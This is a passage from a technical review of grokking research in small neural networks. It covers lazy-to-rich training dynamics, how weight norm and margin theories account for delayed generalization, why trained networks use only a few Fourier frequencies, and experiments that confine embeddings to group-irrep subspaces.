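Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) studied such networks in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, where "rich" means training that changes the features. They propose that grokking requires starting features that suit the task badly, training that begins in the kernel regime, and enough data for the network to generalize eventually but not immediately.

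The main example is a network that learns the square of the input's component along one hidden direction in D-dimensional data. The network needs about D² examples if it keeps its starting features, but only about D if it learns new ones. For training sets between these sizes, it begins by fitting the data with its starting features, including linear ones that are useless for this task, and the test error rises. Later the neurons turn toward the hidden direction and the test error falls. When the starting features suited the task less well, the test error took longer to fall but ended lower, because the network had to learn better features.

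Kumar and colleagues controlled how lazy the training was by multiplying the network's output by a constant, subtracting the initial output and adjusting the learning rate to match. A large constant produces lazy training because small changes in the weights then have large effects on the output. Reducing the constant removed the delay on handwritten digits and in the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, without changing the size of the starting weights. *Position* (2025) treats the size of the starting weights relative to the targets as the common factor in such experiments.

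This experiment is weaker evidence than it seems for Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that the weight norm isn't fundamental. In a homogeneous network of degree ν, multiplying the output by a constant gives the same function as multiplying all the weights by the ν-th root of that constant. Changing the output scale is therefore much like changing the starting norm and adjusting the learning rate and weight decay to match. Their own measurements on a two-layer network agree with this, since doubling the starting weights had about the same effect as quadrupling the output constant.

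Kumar and colleagues also have stronger evidence, from a network of 100 neurons that they trained on 90 percent of the table for addition modulo 23, with squared error, plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network generalized late while its weight norm increased, so a falling norm can't explain the delay. Neither can a growing margin, for the reasons given earlier about squared error. The remaining training error presumably drives the features to change, since they describe the early fit as imperfect. If the fixed features fitted the data exactly, the gradient would be zero and training would stop.

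### Structure that changes before and after the jump

In modular addition, the restricted loss starts to fall long before test accuracy rises. This contradicts the simplest form of the kernel account, which implies that features start to change only when test accuracy rises. Chou and colleagues also found that features change earlier, using measures that require no knowledge of the circuit. They analyzed the last hidden layer separately from the output weights in networks trained on addition modulo 113, products in S5 and sparse parity. The hidden layer improved slowly and steadily before test accuracy rose, while the output weights remained fitted to the training examples.

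That is compatible with Mohamadi and colleagues' measurements, because they found little change in the kernel before the network fitted its training data, not before it generalized. It also doesn't contradict Lyu and colleagues' sharp transition, which they prove for extremely large starting weights. With ordinary starting weights, the network can already be learning features during much of the flat stretch.

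The structure also continues to change after test accuracy has risen. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, measured the effective rank of the embedding, which is roughly the number of directions it uses to a substantial degree. In networks without attention, with their weight norm held fixed, two neighboring settings gave these values:

| Norm setting | Effective rank when test accuracy rose | After long training |
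|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | about 46 | about 42 |
| 1.05 | about 48 | about 12 |

The network at 1.00 generalized only partly. When test accuracy rose, the two networks looked almost the same, and only long training revealed the difference. For comparison, six equally strong frequencies would give a rank of 12. The rank at the transition was three to five times its final value in these networks and 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value in a transformer. Compression lagged the transition by at least 10,000 steps in the networks without attention. Adding only layer normalization to a transformer reduced the share of compression completed by the transition from 87 to 25 percent.

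In some of the networks with the lowest norm settings, the rank leveled off and then collapsed a second time, so even long training can end too early. The maximum-margin theorems describe a limit, and weights recorded when test accuracy rises may seem to contradict them only because the weights are still changing.

Other quantities change earlier. Truong cites work by Sivasankar in which a measure of how well the Fourier components are synchronized reached its final level about 1,700 steps before generalization. Truong and colleagues examined the spectral entropy of the last hidden layer, which is close to 1 if the activations vary equally in all directions and close to 0 if they vary in only one. In all ten runs of a one-layer transformer on modular arithmetic, it fell below about 0.61 before generalization, by an average of 1,020 steps. Researchers can compute spectral entropy during training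 because, unlike restricted loss, it doesn't require the key frequencies. But they still need earlier runs to find the threshold, which was 0.655 for S5.

To test whether the fall in entropy matters, Truong and colleagues prevented it by mixing the network's internal representations. This delayed generalization by 5,020 steps, with fairly weak statistical support (p = 0.044). When they also kept the weight norm on its usual course, the delay was 8,304 steps and the statistical support was much stronger, so a change in norm can't account for the delay. But mixing representations may damage useful features in ways other than raising the entropy, and the researchers don't claim to have established a cause in the strict sense. Networks without attention didn't generalize even though their entropy fell, so the fall isn't sufficient for generalization.

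### Norm, efficiency and features

One version of the norm account holds that generalization requires the norm to fall. The kernel account contradicts this, and the runs with a rising norm show that the kernel account is right on this point. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still described it as unclear whether the norm has any causal role. But the later experiments that held the norm fixed showed that it strongly affects the timing, which is expected under the kernel account because larger weights can fit the data with smaller changes in direction.

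Under weight decay, the two accounts can describe the same process. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyzes training as a fast phase that ends near the kernel solution, followed by a slow phase in which the norm of the weights decreases while they continue to fit the training data. In this analysis, the decrease in norm moves the network away from its initial features.

The kernel account also explains why the generalizing circuit develops more slowly than the memorizing one, which the efficiency account of Varma and colleagues assumes. Random starting features are enough to memorize the training pairs, but the waves require new features. To determine which features will replace the old ones, the kernel account needs an added preference, such as one for efficiency or a large margin.

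Ungrokking shows most clearly why an explanation based on circuit efficiency is needed. A preference for the more efficient circuit can explain why these networks went back to memorizing, but a slow exit from the kernel regime can't, because they had left their random starting features long before.

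## Testing the optimality predictions against trained networks

Researchers can check five predictions of the margin theorems in a trained network. Strictly, the theorems cover only the first column of results below. In the last column, the network learns an embedding that feeds into a further layer of weights.

| Prediction | Quadratic, L2,3 penalty | ReLU, one-hot inputs | Trained embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
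| One frequency or irrep per neuron | Almost exactly | Nearly, with about 90% of the power or more | One dominates in most neurons |
| Phase rule | Follows from the measured margin | Holds | Holds closely in simple transformers |
| Every frequency or irrep present | Yes | Yes | No, usually a handful |
| Equal margin on all examples | Follows from the measured margin | Not if the inputs share weights | Not in pizza networks |
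| Value of the margin | Matches | No prediction | No prediction |

The first column comes from Morwani and colleagues, who measured the margin on the worst example and found it close to the theoretical maximum. This also settles the row on equal margins, because no network's average margin can exceed that maximum. If the worst example is close to it, few examples can be far above it.

In networks that share weights between the two inputs, the correct answer's lead is far from equal across input pairs. In the idealized network of He and colleagues, it is four times as large when the inputs are equal as when they differ. The theorem assumes separate weights for the two inputs, so this limits its scope but doesn't refute it.

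The impurities in the first row depend partly on network width. McCracken and colleagues found that secondary frequencies faded as they widened their one-layer networks. In very wide networks, a few neurons learned waves at half a whole-number frequency, which the theorem doesn't allow.

### The missing frequencies

Trained networks differ most clearly from the predictions in the number of frequencies they use. Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five of the 56 possible frequencies. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained networks without attention and found that three to five frequencies remained after training. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports four in a transformer that multiplies modulo 113, which is equivalent to addition modulo 112 when zero is excluded.

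A network doesn't need every frequency to answer correctly. Wang and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with random phases that obey the phase rule gets every sum right with probability approaching 1 as its width grows, whichever nonzero frequencies it uses. It is unclear why some networks still use all of them and others don't.

Several suspects have good alibis:

- **Attention.** Ding and colleagues' networks had none, and neither did McCracken and colleagues' simpler networks, which also dropped to a handful of frequencies once they had a trained embedding.
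- **Partial data.** McCracken and colleagues normally trained on 90 percent of the pairs, with and without an embedding. Li and colleagues trained on half the table and still found every frequency. The recurrent networks in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* used six to eight frequencies whether they saw 30 or 70 percent of it.
- **Stopping early.** In Ding and colleagues' runs, the losing frequencies decayed almost to zero. More training would probably not bring them back.
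- **Activation.** Morwani and colleagues' ReLU network used every frequency, and so did that of He and colleagues.

Limited width is a less likely explanation for the missing frequencies than it seems. For p = 113, the theorem's construction needs 448 neurons, and Nanda and colleagues' transformer had 512. Its embedding had 128 dimensions, more than the 112 needed for a cosine and a sine for each of the 56 frequencies. But Ding and colleagues saw more frequencies survive when they enlarged the embedding from 16 to 128 dimensions, so size has some effect.

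The remaining factor is an additional layer of weights, either an embedding or a second hidden layer. McCracken and colleagues identified this factor but couldn't explain it. Their logarithmic bound on the number of frequencies needed doesn't explain it, because the bound holds equally for the one-hot networks that use every frequency.

The norm may be the missing piece. Morwani and colleagues' two runs don't rule it out, because each used the norm that matches its network: L2,3 for quadratic neurons and L2 for ReLU. With an extra layer, ordinary weight decay no longer matches. Here is a rough calculation, which none of these papers makes. Suppose m frequencies are equally strong and each has its own directions in every layer. In a ReLU network with L layers of weights, a frequency's output grows with the L-th power of its norm. Under the L2 norm, each frequency gets 1/√m of the total, so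 the normalized margin is proportional to

(lead of the sum of m cosines) / m^(L/2)

For p = 113, this gives:

| Layers of weights | One frequency | The transformer's five | All 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (one-hot inputs, one hidden layer) | 0.0015 | 0.48 | 1.01 |
| 3 (with an embedding) | 0.0015 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.0015 | 0.096 | 0.018 |

Margins can only be meaningfully compared within a row. With two layers, using all the frequencies gives twice the margin of using the five, but with three layers, using the five gives 1.6 times the margin of using them all. So a preference for large margins could itself explain why deeper networks use few frequencies.

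This is only a comparison of three idealized networks, and a real transformer isn't exactly homogeneous. The comparison also doesn't explain the effect of embedding size. McCracken and colleagues found larger average margins in embedding networks with more frequencies, but those are raw margins, and the calculation concerns margins relative to the weight norm. Normalizing them would be an easy first test.

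Training dynamics offer another explanation, and both may well be true. Without an embedding, each neuron settles on a frequency early and independently, so a wide network ends up with all of them. With an embedding, every neuron receives the same waves, and a frequency that starts ahead can come to dominate the whole network. Ding and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They found a correlation of 0.85 between a frequency's initial strength in the embedding and its survival rate. A frequency nearly always survived when they strengthened it well beyond the rest before training, and rarely survived when they weakened it.

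The number of frequencies a network needs also depends on how it is trained. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks for p = 31 trained by backpropagation with the Adam optimizer needed 6.7 frequencies on average to recover 95 percent of their accuracy, while those trained with an alternative learning rule called DFC needed 9.3. A theorem about the best possible weights can't explain this difference unless at least one of the rules fails to reach those weights.

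### Prediction or later explanation

Morwani and colleagues present their theorems as an explanation of the circuit that Nanda and colleagues had already published. They also chose the activation and the norm that make the proof work. Deriving one frequency per neuron is therefore not much of a test, because they might have tried another norm if the proof had given a different result.

Two results are harder to dismiss as tailored to what was already known. The value of the margin was new, and its formula has no adjustable constant. The requirement that every frequency appear conflicted with the best-known circuit, which used only five. A theory tailored to that circuit would be unlikely to include this requirement, yet it held for the networks that meet the theorem's conditions.

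A real prediction would concern a result that nobody has looked for, leave nothing to adjust afterward, and differ from what rival accounts predict. Li and colleagues' extension to more inputs meets the first condition, and their network for four inputs and p = 47 used all 23 frequencies, as predicted. But anyone might have guessed that result from the two-input case.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) comes closer, though its theory is about training, not margins. The paper replaces the one-hot inputs with shifted copies of a single pattern, a mixture of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. For p = 20, a quadratic network learned the waves one after another, strongest first, as the theory predicts.

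The calculation about missing frequencies suggests a sharper test of the margin account: training two quadratic networks with one-hot inputs that differ only in the penalty, one with ordinary L2 and the other with L2,3. These networks have the same exponent as the three-layer ReLU network, so under the L2 penalty five frequencies should again give a larger margin than all 56. If training finds the largest margin, the L2,3 network should keep every frequency and the L2 network should lose most of them. If both keep every frequency, training probably failed to find the largest margin, since a balanced network with every frequency can be a stationary point without being optimal. Another good test would be whether networks trained on S6 lack sign neurons, as the theory implies.

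### Computing the destination from the group

In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (November 2026) tried to make grokking predictable. They propose that a network trained on a group task spends the delay before it generalizes searching for a particular subspace. They call this the right subspace and compute it from the group's multiplication table before training.

Each coordinate of an embedding gives one number per group element, so for S5 it is a list of 120 numbers. For an irrep with dimension d and character χ, the matrix

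P = (d/|G|) · sum over g of χ(g)\* · T(g)

extracts the part of such a list that belongs to the irrep. Here the star denotes the complex conjugate, and T(g) is the permutation matrix that moves the entry for x to the position of gx. The part has d² dimensions. For modular addition, combining an irrep with its conjugate gives the cosine and sine of one frequency.

The definition of the right subspace combines four ingredients, and they have different foundations:

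- **The candidates rest on symmetry.** Jeong and colleagues prove that a projector respects multiplication of the group elements from both sides only if it keeps some irreps whole and removes the others.
- **Faithfulness rests on information.** The chosen irreps must together distinguish every element from the identity. The sign irrep fails because it treats all even permutations alike.
- **Completeness rests on margin.** The embedding must contain all d² dimensions of each chosen irrep. Jeong and colleagues justify this with the readout from Morwani and colleagues' theorem, which uses every matrix entry and loses margin when entries are missing.
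- **Minimality rests on neither symmetry nor margin.** They choose the smallest faithful set, which for S5 means one four-dimensional irrep and a subspace of 16 dimensions.

The last two ingredients are the most debatable. The maximum-margin quadratic network for S5 uses all six non-trivial irreps, which span 119 of the 120 dimensions, so the theorem doesn't predict a small subspace. But Jeong and colleagues' networks have an embedding layer, and by the reasoning above, that may favor fewer irreps.

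Completeness isn't necessary for correct answers either. The circuit that Wu and colleagues found for the standard irrep uses one fixed vector y, so each input needs only four of the 16 dimensions, as long as the two inputs use matching ones. Fixing y breaks a symmetry of the task, but Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent need not preserve that symmetry.

### Giving the network the subspace

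Their main experiments use a ReLU network with separate embeddings for the two inputs, trained with AdamW on 40 percent of the S5 table. All 20 untouched runs memorized their training pairs by step 390. They define the grokking step as the step at which a run reaches 95 percent test accuracy. The median grokking step was 64,050, with a range of 27,600 to 160,500.

When they confined the embeddings to the right subspace at every step, the median fell to 150. The controls make it unlikely that any small subspace would do:

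| Change to the embeddings | Result |
|---|---|
| Confine them to the right subspace | Generalizes at step 150 |
| Project them onto it once, before training | Generalizes at steps 240 to 270 |
| Confine them to a random subspace | Never fits the training pairs |
| Rotate them toward a random subspace before training | No faster |
| Limit their rank to 48 or less, with free choice of directions | No faster |
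| Confine them to half of an irrep's dimensions | Never generalizes |
| Confine them to the 16 main directions of a trained network | Generalizes, then stalls at 97% |

The half-irrep control supports completeness, but a stricter test would give the two inputs the matching four-dimensional halves that Wu and colleagues' circuit uses.

The effect doesn't depend on weight decay, since the confined network also generalized without it. It also appeared on 12 groups with up to 720 elements and in transformers with one to 12 layers. With random minibatches, or with momentum in place of AdamW, unconfined networks showed no plateau, but confining them to the right subspace still made them generalize 74 and 22 times sooner, respectively. Seven published methods for speeding up grokking were slower than confinement by one to three orders of magnitude. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the subspace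 gives the network part of the answer, and Jeong and colleagues offer it as a measuring instrument, not a training method.

They also tried partial help. Alignment is the share of an embedding's squared norm that lies in the right subspace, and a random start on S5 has about 16/120, or 0.133. Before seeing any data, they wrote down five candidate formulas for how the initial alignment α affects the grokking step. The one they expected fitted best:

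grokking step = t₀ + C / α^p

Here t₀, C and p are fitted constants, and p isn't the modulus. When fitted only to runs with rotated starting embeddings, the formula predicted a median of 63,158 steps for the untouched runs, an error of 1.4 percent. The other four formulas were off by at least 29 percent. The prediction comes from a fitted curve, though, and not from the group. The exponent was 3.2 for one set of random seeds and 4.4 for another, so only the form of the curve carries over from one set to the other.

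### Taking the subspace away

The opposite experiment confines the embeddings to irreps that can't distinguish all elements. If these irreps all map the same K elements to the identity matrix, the group splits into cosets of size K whose members get the same embedding, and no later layer can separate them. The best possible accuracy over the whole multiplication table is then 1/K. With only the trivial and sign irreps, K is 60 and the best possible accuracy is 1.7 percent.

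Jeong and colleagues computed such ceilings for 163 configurations of groups, tasks and irreps. The tasks included three other expressions, such as aba⁻¹. The networks leveled off an average of 3.0 percent from the ceiling, in relative terms, and never more than a fifth away. Some results exactly matched what the researchers had calculated beforehand. When they confined the output layer as well and removed every faithful irrep of S5, all ten runs got 149 of the 8,640 test pairs right. When they removed the sign irrep too, all ten got 75 right.

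These figures are impressive but provide little evidence about grokking. A network can't beat the ceiling, for the same reason that nobody can tell apart two cards with identical faces, but the experiment shows that trained networks come close to it. Jeong and colleagues concede that the ceilings confirm the accounting but not the search, so the main claim depends on the timing experiments.

### Runs that find it on their own

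In the 20 unmodified runs, the embeddings moved toward the right subspace long before test accuracy rose. Median alignment was 0.545 at the grokking step and 0.905 after convergence. At step 10,000, the sign irrep accounted for 96 percent of the group-structured part of the logits, though it alone can't raise accuracy above 1/60. The four-dimensional irrep overtook it only late in the delay before grokking.

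Eight runs generalized fully even though their alignment stopped between 0.33 and 0.58, which rules out the strong reading of the hypothesis, that a network must reach the subspace to succeed. The two least aligned runs were also the two slowest. These runs may be compatible with another result, despite the apparent conflict: networks confined to an approximate version of the subspace generalized only above a threshold between 0.85 and 0.93. Confinement removes whatever the approximate subspace leaves out. An unconfined network may have everything it needs plus much that it doesn't use, which would lower its alignment because alignment measures only a proportion.

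Jeong and colleagues rotated embeddings during training to test whether alignment matters or only correlates with something else that does. Rotating them toward the right subspace at step 5,000 shortened the delay by a factor of 2.2 and helped in all five runs. The same rotation at step 30,000 shortened it by a factor of only 1.4. Restarting without a rotation reproduced the original run exactly, so the interruption didn't cause the shorter delay.

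This is the best evidence that alignment helps set the timing. It is less clear that "search" is the right word, because rotating the embeddings away from the subspace did not slow the networks down. The embeddings returned to it within 1,400 steps, and the researchers don't know why. Making the gradient noise 100 times as powerful changed the delay by only about 10 percent. Weight decay had a much larger effect and accounted for most of the variation in the delay, which ranged from 45,700 to 137,600 steps.

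The theory also doesn't determine which of S5's two faithful four-dimensional irreps a network will learn, the standard one or its product with the sign, because both give 16-dimensional subspaces. All 20 runs ended with the standard irrep, regardless of which was stronger at the start. Raising the signed irrep's initial alignment to 0.15 changed the outcome in three of ten runs, and raising it to 0.18 changed it in all ten. Jeong and colleagues can't explain this default, and a comparison of characters favors the signed irrep instead. Wu and colleagues' neuron count fits better, because the standard irrep needs a smaller circuit.

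The method works only when the group acts explicitly on the inputs, as it does on one-hot vectors. If another network encodes the inputs first, the projector is no better than a random one, and for tasks without algebraic structure there is no subspace to compute.

### What proofs and dissections can each establish

The certificate pair proves in a few lines that no better arrangement of weights exists. Researchers can't show this by taking trained networks apart, however many they examine, because a proof must also cover networks that nobody has trained. The theorem also gives the maximum normalized margin, without which researchers couldn't tell whether a value of 0.00046 was close to optimal.

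Dissecting a trained network shows which solution it reached and whether it relies on that solution. Deleting the waves from Nanda and colleagues' transformer ruined its answers, which no theorem about optimal weights could have established. Dissection also revealed things the margin theorems had not led anyone to expect, including the small second wave in ReLU neurons and the 45 of 100 S5 networks that don't follow Wu and colleagues' formula.

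Neither kind of work shows how long training takes to reach the optimum. That requires a theory of training or an experiment that changes a network partway through training, as Jeong and colleagues did with their rotations.
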